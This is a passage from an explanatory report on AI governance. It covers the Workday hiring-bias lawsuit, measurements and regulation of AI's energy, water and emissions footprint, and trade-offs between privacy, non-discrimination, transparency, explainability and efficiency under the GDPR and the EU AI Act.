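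In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this was low. More than 15,000 people have since joined. According to HR Dive, Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has also let claims under California law continue because the company has its headquarters there.

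On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to dissolve the age collective and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools, and that for most of the people who joined there is no evidence that the tools ever scored them. The data the applicants obtained contains no ages, and their expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

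Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair. If 100 people apply for one job, 99 will be rejected or hear nothing whether or not the software discriminates. A useful test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the tools, which requires logs and the applicants' ages.

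The court has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its tools discriminated. The hearing on 9 March 2027 will be about whether the applicants can sue as a group. If they can't, most will probably have to give up, because few people can afford to investigate a vendor's software over a single rejected application.

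## Environmental sustainability

AI's environmental footprint is the sum of a vast number of small effects, so its measured size depends heavily on which ones an assessor counts. Nobody can trace climate harm to a single chatbot query the way a rejected job applicant can trace her harm to a particular decision.

| Effect | Usual unit | Where it arises | Easily left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Kilowatt-hours (kWh) | Training models, answering requests, cooling | Failed training runs, machines on standby |
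| Emissions | Grams or tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Power stations, chip factories, construction | Making the chips |
| Water | Litres consumed | Cooling systems, power stations, chip factories | Power stations |
| Materials | Kilograms of antimony equivalent | Mining of metals | Pollution from the mines |
| Hardware waste | Kilograms, or the share reused | Discarded servers | What happens after a recycler collects them |

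The measured footprint of training alone depends on which runs are counted. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, a life-cycle study of the speech model Moshi, includes early experiments, debugging and failed runs as well as the run that produced the final model. If an assessor counts only the final run, a developer who needed twenty attempts looks as efficient as one who needed two.

A footprint also isn't enough to determine whether a system is sustainable, because that depends on how much the climate or a river can bear and on everything else people use electricity and water for. An assessor can measure the emissions from a chatbot's answer but can't calculate from them what limit the chatbot should meet.

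### The footprint of AI and AI for the environment

A company can use AI to protect the environment while its data centres harm the environment. The OECD principle on benefits for people and the planet covers both the protection and the harm, so a company could claim to follow the principle because its AI forecasts floods, however much electricity the company uses.

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* estimates that nine of its products helped others cut emissions by 41 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2025. The nine include fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, Nest thermostats and Waymo's driverless cars. Such estimates compare what happened with what would have happened without the product, which nobody can observe. A city that uses Google's software to retime its traffic lights may also count the saving as its own. The benefits may be real, but they are much less certain than metered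 electricity use, so a company should report them separately and not subtract them from its footprint.

### Emissions per request

The emissions from one request come from the electricity it uses and from a share of the hardware:

emissions per request = energy per request × emissions per kWh + hardware emissions / number of requests

If making a server emits 2 tonnes of CO2e and the server handles 200 million requests in its life, each request accounts for 0.01 g of those emissions. If the company replaces the server after half as many requests, each accounts for 0.02 g. Discarding hardware early therefore raises the manufacturing emissions per request, even when the new machines use less power.

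The best published figures for this formula come from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They put the energy for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, and the hardware term at 0.010 g (in their version, this also includes direct emissions). For electricity, they used 94 g per kWh:

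0.00024 kWh × 94 g + 0.010 g ≈ 0.033 g

That 94 g is a *market-based* figure, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. The *location-based* figure excludes those purchases and uses the average for the grids that supply the data centres. For Google it was 345 g, which raises the result to 0.093 g per prompt, nearly three times as much.

Both methods are honest. Long-term contracts for clean energy can pay for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built. But a data centre may still run on gas at night, and a contract for existing wind power may only change who gets credit for it. An auditor should ask for both figures. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) cites earlier research that found location and infrastructure can change emissions by orders of magnitude, so a single figure reported without its electricity source is nearly useless for comparing models.

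### What Google counted

Many earlier measurements covered only the energy AI chips used while they were working. Elsworth and colleagues calculated one product's energy use that way, and then by a method that counted more than the active chips.

| Energy per median prompt | Narrow method | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | Left out | 0.06 Wh |
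| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | Left out | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | Left out | 0.02 Wh |
| **Total** | **0.10 Wh** | **0.24 Wh** |

The full method gives a total 2.4 times as high as the narrow method, but the components that the narrow method omits explain only 0.10 Wh of the difference. The other 0.04 Wh arises because the narrow method samples the most efficient tenth of data centres, as a well-run benchmark would, while the full method averages across all of them. An assessor who added the missing components to a benchmark result would therefore still underestimate the energy used in practice.

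The full method still excludes training, outside networks and users' devices. It also reports a median, which Elsworth and colleagues chose because a few very demanding prompts distort the average. A median suits a description of a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. If 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten use 10 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh, but the average is about 1.2 Wh, five times as high.

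The water figure, 0.26 millilitres or about five drops, covers cooling at the data centre. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports researchers' objection that the real figure is far higher when the water used by power plants is included. If those plants consumed 2 litres per kWh, for example, they would add 0.48 millilitres per query and nearly triple the total.

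Google still cites the measurement on its sustainability page *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, but warns that energy per prompt can change with new models and new usage habits. The measurement uses Google's internal data about its machines, so outsiders can check the calculations but can't verify the data.

### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

The French developer Mistral AI took a broader approach for its model Mistral Large 2. The company's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers greenhouse gases, water and materials, including the manufacture of servers.

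| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median Gemini text prompt | 400-token response from the assistant Le Chat |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| Materials | Not reported | 0.16 mg of antimony equivalent |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not disclosed |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based |

Mistral's emissions look about 35 times as high as Google's, or about 12 times as high when both are calculated with location-based accounting. The remaining difference could come from longer answers, a less efficient model, dirtier grids or a fuller count of hardware, but nobody outside the company can separate these causes without Mistral's energy use per response. A buyer who concluded that Gemini was 35 times as clean would mostly be comparing accounting methods. Mistral deserves credit for publishing a more complete figure even though it makes the company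 look worse.

Training the model and using it for 18 months produced 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. That equals the emissions from about 18 billion responses at 1.14 g each. Unless people used the model on roughly that scale, much of the total must come from training, which the figure per response leaves out. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create* reports that training and use together accounted for 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water, but these percentages don't separate the two.

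The analysis also estimated material depletion at 660 kg of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each metal by its scarcity, based on reserves and extraction rates. Mistral equates this to extracting about 280 kg of gold. The unit does not measure local damage from mining, such as river pollution. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has published a reliable inventory of what goes into making AI chips.

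Mistral proposes requiring developers to publish the total environmental impact of training and the impact of each additional response. A third figure, the share of the life-cycle impact that comes from use, would be optional. It is worth requiring too, because it shows whether a developer trained a model that hardly anyone used.

### Newer estimates and larger tasks

The disclosures of 2026 shift attention from the footprint of individual prompts to companies' total resource use and emissions. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, its water consumption by 34% to 10.9 billion gallons, and its emissions by 18%, the largest annual increase it has reported. Manufacturing AI hardware caused much of the increase in emissions. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise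 25%* reports that emissions from the company's own operations fell slightly, so a report limited to operations would have shown a decrease in emissions.

Percentages can hide growth in the same way. Google kept 88% of its data centres' operational waste out of disposal in 2025. If a company keeps that share constant while its waste doubles from 100 to 200 tonnes, the amount it throws away also doubles, from 12 to 24 tonnes. Google also salvaged more than 7.5 million components from old hardware for reuse. This figure is more useful because reused components replace newly manufactured ones.

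The typical request is also changing. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of energy use and adjusts them, where possible, to include the server and the data centre's overhead.

| Task | Energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

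The 33 estimates for a short chat answer differ by up to a factor of 100, but the five that describe ordinary production systems, including Google's, agree within a factor of 1.8. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing estimates that cover different models and use different system boundaries.

The figure for coding agents is much less reliable, since it comes from one analyst's own usage logs and assumptions about energy per token, but even the low end is about 180 times the energy of a chat answer. A billion short chat answers a day would draw an average of about 14 megawatts, while a billion agent tasks a day would draw more than 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. A company that reports only its median text prompt could leave out most of its AI energy use.

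Outsiders have to estimate the environmental impact of commercial models whose developers publish nothing. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method that runs open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. The *CLEER Dashboard* includes idle capacity, cooling, and emissions from building the hardware and the data centre. By default it assumes on-site gas power at 640 g per kWh, almost seven times Google's market-based figure, though users can change this. It also gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so a model that gives long answers looks as efficient as a concise one.

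### The AI Energy Score

The AI Energy Score compares the energy use of AI models directly. Its developers run each model on a standard task with the same type of chip, Nvidia's H100, measure the energy the chips use and give the model a star rating relative to other models. This controls for hardware, location and energy contracts, so a model's developer can't improve its rating by buying wind power.

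The measurement leaves out the rest of the server and the data centre. The project suggests adding 30% for the server and multiplying by 1.2 for data-centre overhead, for a combined factor of 1.56. Elsworth and colleagues found a factor of about 1.7 for Google's own systems, but theirs also includes idle machines. If everyone applies the same factor to every model, the choice of factor changes the absolute figures but not the ranking.

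A more serious problem is that the test runs one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many together to keep their chips busy. Batching may help some models more than others. If model A uses 1.0 Wh per request alone and 0.5 Wh in a batch, while model B uses 1.2 Wh alone and 0.3 Wh in a batch, the test will favour A even though B uses less energy in practice. Published measurements of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters differ about sixfold between methods.

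A buyer also needs to know how well each model does the job. A model that uses 1 Wh per attempt but needs three attempts uses more energy than one that uses 2 Wh and succeeds the first time. For an employer's ranking software, energy per correctly assessed application would be a better metric than energy per answer. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) observes that people have benchmarked language models extensively for accuracy, speed and cost, but not for sustainability.

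### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts this use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. World consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity that year.

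These totals cover everything data centres do, including video streaming and email. Bahi cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI servers will account for 31% of the total in 2026. The trade publication Enlit, drawing on the IEA's work, reports that electricity use in 2025 rose by 50% in data centres focused on AI and by 17% in all data centres, while electricity demand worldwide rose by 3%.

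The projection for 2030 is uncertain. Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh, a quarter above the IEA's figure. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* sets out three alternatives to the agency's 2025 central projection, with faster growth, higher efficiency and slower growth. The central projection has barely changed since then, although investment has risen sharply. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the lack of change to shortages of grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and memory chips.

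Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity, but this figure doesn't measure their effect on a local grid. If a town's grid has 100 megawatts to spare, a single data centre could use all of it.

### From Parliament's proposals to the AI Act

In January 2022, Marie Toussaint and David Cormand, Green members of the European Parliament, proposed that the AI Act address these effects directly (European Parliament, *Amendments 68*, 2022). They wanted developers to report training time, resource use and expected energy use, and to send carbon reports to regulators. They also proposed a "proportionality framework" for stopping the training of a model if its predicted environmental harm exceeded its benefits, or if a solution without AI worked equally well. The framework would have been hard to apply to general-purpose models, because nobody knows what such a model will be good for before training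 it. Both proposals were also in recitals, which are not legally binding.

The full Parliament's position of June 2023 was less radical but would have created real duties. The table compares it with the 2024 wording of the final Act.

| Parliament's position, 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Protect the environment from harmful effects of AI | Article 1 keeps the aim, but the high-risk duties concern health, safety and fundamental rights |
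| High-risk systems must be able to log their energy use, resource use and environmental impact | No such duty |
| Developers of foundation models must use standards to cut energy use and waste, and make consumption measurable | Annex XI: providers of general-purpose models document known or estimated energy consumption |
| Everyone must make their best efforts on environmental well-being | Voluntary codes under Article 95 |

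The surviving duty in Annex XI is weak. It requires providers to document their energy use but doesn't limit it, so a provider that uses ten times as much energy as a competitor can still comply. Providers have to give the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. A provider that doesn't know its energy use can estimate it from the computing resources it used.

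The annex also doesn't define what to count. One provider could report 5 gigawatt-hours for its final training run, while another could report 12 because it included failed runs, and both figures would be true. The Act lets the Commission set measurement methods, which would make the figures more comparable than another voluntary code would.

Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for documents on improving the resource performance of AI systems, such as by lowering the energy use of high-risk systems, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, CEN and CENELEC had published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, CEN/CLC/TR 18145:2025, by July. Technical reports contain no requirements, so a company can't comply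 with one or fail it. A draft standard on evaluating the environmental impact of AI systems, prEN 18287, was still in development. It could be more useful, especially if it fixes the boundary, the unit of work and the method of counting electricity.

### Does efficiency reduce total energy use?

Improving efficiency is the most appealing remedy because it also saves companies money. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used for the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Total energy use keeps rising even though, according to Enlit, the IEA found that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year.

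One explanation is the *rebound effect*. Efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it, which cancels some of the saving. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, and some people expect more efficient AI to increase energy consumption in the same way.

Whether total use falls depends on how strongly people respond to the lower cost. Assume that cost is proportional to energy, and that each 1% fall in cost increases the number of tasks by about *e*%. If energy per task falls to a fraction *k* of its former level:

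- the number of tasks is multiplied by *k*^(−*e*);
- total energy is multiplied by *k* × *k*^(−*e*) = *k*^(1−*e*).

If energy efficiency improves tenfold (*k* = 0.1) and *e* = 0.5, people run about three times as many tasks and total energy use falls by 68%. If *e* = 1.2, they run about 16 times as many and total energy use rises by 58%. Efficiency gains reduce total energy use only when *e* is below 1.

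Rising totals don't prove that *e* is above 1, because use might have grown without efficiency gains, and nobody observed how much it would have grown. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If better models and marketing would have quadrupled the number of tasks without efficiency gains, electricity use would have quadrupled too, and efficiency prevented most of that increase. If high costs would have limited growth to 20% without those gains, efficiency caused much of the actual increase.

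More efficient models don't necessarily reduce total electricity use during the shortages that the IEA describes. A company that can't get more chips or grid connections runs every machine it has, so a more efficient model lets it serve more customers with the same electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* also notes that more people are using AI and that energy-intensive uses are spreading. Switching from a chat answer to an agent that uses hundreds of times as much energy can cancel out several years of ordinary efficiency gains.

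The evidence shows that a company's footprint does not necessarily shrink when its models use less energy per prompt, but it is too weak to show that making models less efficient would help. Regulators should ask for both energy per task and total energy, since either can improve while the other gets worse.

### Where should a limit apply?

A limit on the model's energy use would target its designers, who can do a lot to reduce it. But "energy per task" is hard to define for a model that does tasks as different as answering trivia and writing software. A cap per request might also prohibit a demanding medical analysis while permitting any number of pointless images.

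Data centres are easier to measure, because they have electricity and water meters. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires reporting from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Fowler and colleagues write that a US bill introduced in March 2026 would require data centres to report on their environmental effects, and that cities including Minneapolis, Denver and Seattle have temporarily restricted data centre construction.

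The choice of metric still matters. The usual one, power usage effectiveness (PUE), divides a data centre's total energy use by the energy its computers use, so the best possible score is 1.0. If a data centre's computers use 100 megawatt-hours a day and its cooling uses 9, its PUE is 1.09. If better software then halves the computers' use to 50 but cooling falls only to 6, the PUE worsens to 1.12, even though total energy use has fallen from 109 to 56. A strict limit on PUE could therefore penalise the operator for saving energy.

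A cap on emissions from power stations, such as the EU's, treats a kilowatt-hour used for AI the same as one used by a steelworks, so officials don't have to decide whether a chatbot's answer justifies its emissions. Under a binding cap, extra demand from data centres mainly raises the price of emission permits and leaves total emissions roughly unchanged. This makes the power grid the best place to limit emissions from electricity, at least where governments are willing to set a strict cap. Many governments are not, and a European cap doesn't cover a chip factory in Asia.

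A carbon cap also does not address local water shortages. Google has funded projects that returned water equal to 78% of its freshwater consumption in 2025, but water restored in one river basin does not relieve a shortage in another. Water limits should therefore be set for each data centre, where a local authority can compare the centre's demand with what the area can supply.

If the grid and the data centre have limits, the model may not need its own, but the provider should still publish how much energy the model uses. An employer choosing software to rank job applicants can't use a data centre's electricity bill to compare the energy use of two models.

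## Conflicts between the requirements

The requirements often support each other, as when logs help an investigator find discrimination, but they can also conflict. An employer that wants to check its hiring software for ethnic bias needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law normally forbids it to record. The OECD calls its AI principles "complementary" in its Recommendation and says that they "should be considered as a whole", but the Recommendation has no rule for such conflicts.

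Some conflicts are logical, meaning that no system could meet both requirements in full. Others are technical, and better methods could remove them. In the rest, an organisation can meet both requirements if it accepts a drawback, such as more work or less secrecy. The best-known logical conflict, between fairness metrics when base rates differ, arises within a single requirement, non-discrimination. Conflicts between different requirements are mostly of the other two kinds.

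### Privacy against non-discrimination

The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. A provider therefore needs an exception to compare ethnic groups, but it can compare men with women under the ordinary rules because sex and age are not on the list.

Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act allowed the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only by providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. According to Recital 9 of the Omnibus, harmful bias can also come from a deployer's actions or from a system outside the high-risk list, such as one that scores applications for public permits. Article 4a has applied since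 August 2026 so that providers can look for bias before their high-risk duties begin.

Everyone who uses the exception must show that the processing is *strictly necessary* to detect and correct bias. For the newly included groups, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute sets six further conditions:

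- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
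- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Most of these are controls an auditor can check. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns them into questions, such as whether the logs record every access to the data and every deletion.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties keeps out independent auditors, although an auditor could still send test code and get totals back, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. The ban also stops an employer from passing applicants' ethnic data to the software's provider. The extension to deployers helps here because the employer can now run the check itself. However, Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias, and an employer that finds it has produced evidence against itself.

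The deletion rule conflicts slightly with traceability. A provider that deletes applicants' ethnic data can't rerun the same test on it two years later. It can keep the totals for each group, the test code and the model version, which is enough to document the result. But it may need to collect new data for later checks, since a corrected system can become biased again, as Amsterdam's did.

### The joint opinion of January 2026

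The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was looser than the final law. It would have allowed processing of sensitive data where "necessary" for high-risk systems, and where "necessary and proportionate" in all other cases.

Two EU bodies responded on 20 January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported the extension in principle because undetected bias may put more people at risk than the processing does. But they wanted a strict necessity standard to apply to everyone, and they wanted the exception limited to cases where the possible harm is serious enough. They also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify the exception, and they found it unclear whether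 the draft created a duty to look for bias.

The legislators accepted most of this. They restored strict necessity, added the example about permits and stated that the extension creates no duty. They limited the kinds of bias that count but did not add a separate test of how serious the bias must be.

The provider that wants the data still judges first whether it is strictly necessary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that leaving this to providers could lead to inconsistent decisions that weaken data protection. The EDPB and EDPS expect the national data protection authorities to supervise these decisions.

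### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

If a less intrusive method worked well enough, processing real ethnic data would not be strictly necessary. One candidate is a *proxy*, an estimate of each person's ethnicity from information such as their name and address.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a common proxy for race on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. They then compared the premium gaps between racial groups when using self-reported race with the gaps when using inferred race.

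| Extra monthly premium compared with white drivers | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian drivers | $2.04 | $1.77 |
| Black drivers | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic drivers | $3.55 | $3.32 |

The proxy understated the gap for Asian drivers by 14% and overstated it for Black drivers by 29%. Two kinds of error explain this. The proxy labelled some White drivers as Black, which lowered the apparent average premium for Black drivers and alone would have reduced the estimated gap to $1.71. But the proxy's mistakes also depended on where people lived, as did premiums, and this raised the estimate again. An auditor with only the proxy could not have known which effect was larger.

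A system can look perfectly fair when a proxy is used for group membership and still be very unfair to the actual groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves the general result. In an invented example, four neighbourhoods of equal size have minority shares of 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%. The proxy labels everyone in the first two as minority and everyone else as majority. A system that selects everyone from the second and fourth neighbourhoods and nobody else selects exactly half of each labelled group, but 35% of actual minority residents and 65% of actual majority residents.

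*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that proxies also raise legal concerns. A company that infers people's ethnicity still creates a record of it, and some of the entries are wrong.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data imitates the patterns in a real dataset with artificial records. Many generators use *differential privacy*, which adds calibrated noise so that adding or removing any one person's data hardly changes the output. An auditor could generate synthetic data, delete the original and run every later test on the synthetic version.

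Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, tried this with 1994 US census data and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The model's selection rates for women and men differed by 19.3 percentage points on the real data but by only 1.1 points on the synthetic data. Yuan and Wang consider synthetic data a good approximation because the error, averaged over several fairness metrics, stayed below 10 points in every experiment. That is a loose standard for an audit, since an auditor who had only the synthetic data would have missed a very large gap.

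Better methods could fix part of this. The generator kept only the strongest links between pairs of characteristics, and results improved when Yuan and Wang made it keep the link between the protected characteristic and the true outcome. But this fix requires the auditor to know in advance which links matter.

The errors can also be larger for the people an audit is meant to protect. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic versions of a more recent American survey, which included about ten times as many white people as Black people. With strong privacy protection, the best generator's errors were about three times as large for Black people as for white people. Errors are larger for small groups because the same amount of noise hides more of their data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) cites a similar finding for noise added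 while training a model.

Synthetic data can shorten the time an organisation keeps ethnic data, but someone must still collect the real sensitive data before anyone can imitate it.

### Totals instead of individual records

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a simple scoring rule to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The rule gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way, and for over ten years nobody noticed that the rule disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

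DUO had no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied totals by origin for each combination of education, age and distance. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and left out very small groups. There were only 160 combinations (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Everyone in a combination got the same score, so the totals were enough to measure the disparity without anyone at DUO learning any student's origin.

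Totals are much less informative for complex software that treats people in the same group differently. Suppose a postcode has 1,000 applicants, of whom 30% belong to a minority, and the software selects 400. It could have selected every minority applicant or none, and the totals would be the same. If 95% of the applicants belong to the minority, the software must have selected between 37% and 42% of them.

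The conflict between privacy and non-discrimination is therefore mainly technical. Totals can remove it for a simple rule, but for complex software the alternatives still fail too often, so the organisation has to accept some loss of privacy. Without real data for comparison, an organisation can't easily tell how badly an alternative fails, so it will often have to rely on published tests like these to show strict necessity.

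### Transparency against security and trade secrets

A government that publishes its fraud rules helps some people cheat. A student who knew DUO's rule could not change her age, but she could claim to live farther from her parents. Publication also lets outsiders ask which groups a rule affects, and the Dutch case shows how long a bias can last when a rule is secret. An agency could publish the factors but keep the exact points secret, which would make cheating harder while still letting outsiders ask which groups are affected.

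Even an ordinary explanation can reveal a trade secret. The phone company's scoring software has four unknown numbers, a starting score and three weights. If the company told every applicant her exact score, a competitor could calculate all four by submitting four suitably chosen applications. This would harm the company, but it doesn't make an explanation impossible. Letting a court or authority decide how much to disclose, as the CJEU does, prevents most of the harm.

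Transparency can conflict with security, because a detailed description of the filter that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks also helps people get around it. Developers can give the details only to regulators and vetted testers, but the public then has to trust those people's conclusions. The conflict is partly technical, since more robust filters would reduce it.

### Detailed logs against data minimisation

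The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows organisations to keep only the personal data they need. But an investigator who wants to know why software ranked someone 74th of 200 applicants may need all 200 CVs.

An employer can resolve part of this conflict by replacing names with codes, keeping the key elsewhere and letting investigators open only the relevant case. The longer it keeps the logs, the more people a data breach would expose. An employer with 10,000 applicants a year holds about 5,000 people's records if it keeps them for six months and 30,000 if it keeps them for three years. A sensible compromise is to keep full logs until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and only totals after that.

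### Explainability against accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consists of meaningful, well-organised variables. She disputes the assumption, held by many developers, that the most accurate models are too complex to understand. One of her examples is a rule for predicting rearrest that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS.

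There are two main reasons to expect this. First, if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is probably simple. Second, people who understand a model can spot errors in the data and correct them, which makes the next version more accurate.

The argument is convincing for credit scores and criminal records, but much weaker for images, speech and free text, where nobody has found simple models that match large neural networks. The conflict therefore exists only for some systems, and a provider can check whether its own is one of them by building the best simple model it can and testing it against the complex one. If the complex model finds 80% of 400 suitable applicants and the simple one finds 78%, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the provider has little reason to choose the model it can't explain.

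### Safety testing against energy use

Extensive testing uses energy, but usually far less than ordinary use does. By the earlier estimates, the 30,000 trials needed to show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 would use about 10 kWh for short chat answers and 4,500 kWh for coding tasks. An agent that performs a million coding tasks a day uses 33 times as much energy each day as the coding test would.

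Safety tests only add to a model's energy use, but a developer should look for savings elsewhere before cutting them. The energy used for testing matters more if the model is rarely used, or if the developer repeats millions of trials after every small update. Even then, the developer could save energy by repeating only the tests that the update might affect.

### Four ways to decide

An organisation can start by discarding options that are worse than another in some respect and better in none. The remaining options form the *Pareto frontier*, on which improving one requirement means worsening another. The table uses real figures from Andrey and colleagues to show the error in their best generator's synthetic data for Black men, when the generator learned one model for everyone and when it learned a separate model for each group.

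| Privacy protection | One model for everyone | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (ε = 1) | 8.60 | 8.12 |
| Medium (ε = 10) | 8.22 | 4.44 |
| Weak (ε = 100) | 11.04 | 2.92 |
| None | 12.03 | 2.98 |

Separate models were better at every level of privacy, for both white and Black people, so an organisation could discard the middle column. It could also discard the version without privacy protection, because the version with weak protection was at least as accurate. That leaves three options, and the organisation can't use the frontier to decide whether halving the error is worth moving from strong to medium protection.

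Another method is to set a minimum for each requirement and then optimise one requirement. A provider might require its software to find at least 70% of suitable applicants and give every group an impact ratio of at least 0.8, then choose the version that uses the least energy. With this method, a large gain in one requirement can't make up for a failure in another. But someone has to justify the minimums, and sometimes no system can meet them all.

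The *proportionality test* suits conflicts involving fundamental rights, but it is little help in choosing between, say, a slightly more accurate model and a slightly more efficient one.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) call for organisations to document their decisions when requirements conflict. An organisation should identify the conflict, evaluate the options by their risk to ethical principles, give reasons for its choice and keep reviewing it. If no option is ethically acceptable, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. Documentation makes a bad decision easier to challenge, but two organisations could document opposite choices equally well.

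### One case, two answers

Suppose an agency like DUO has three ways to check its scoring rule for bias. It can look for groups of students with unusually high scores without using any data on origin. It can ask the statistics office for totals by origin. Or it can record the origin of each of its 250,000 students. The margins of error in this example are invented.

| Option | Data on origin at the agency | Margin of error for the gap between groups |
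|---|---|---|
| Search for unusual groups | None | Cannot measure the gap |
| Totals | Numbers for 160 combinations | ±1 percentage point |
| Individual records | Every student's origin | ±0.1 percentage points |

(The first option is more useful than it looks. When Holstege and colleagues tried it on DUO's data from 2014, it picked out a group in which the rule rated 50% of students high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two groups. But they needed the totals to estimate that 41% of that group had a non-European background.)

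If the agency sets fixed minimums, it might require a method that can detect a gap of five percentage points and, for any personal data, pseudonymisation, restricted access and deletion within a year. A method that uses totals and one that uses individual records would both meet these minimums. If the agency then chooses the more accurate one, it will use individual records.

Under the proportionality test, the agency has to choose totals because they are less intrusive and also reveal any gap of five points. Recording every student's origin is therefore unnecessary, however well the agency protects the data.

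The agency could have reached the same answer with fixed minimums by optimising privacy instead of accuracy. This is a weakness of the method, because choosing what to optimise can decide the result before anyone compares the options. For systems under the AI Act, Article 4a settles the choice in favour of totals, because it allows the use of sensitive data only if other data would not be effective. If the rule used 200 factors instead of three, the totals might no longer reveal a five-point gap, and individual records could then pass both tests.

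## Who sets the standards and who checks

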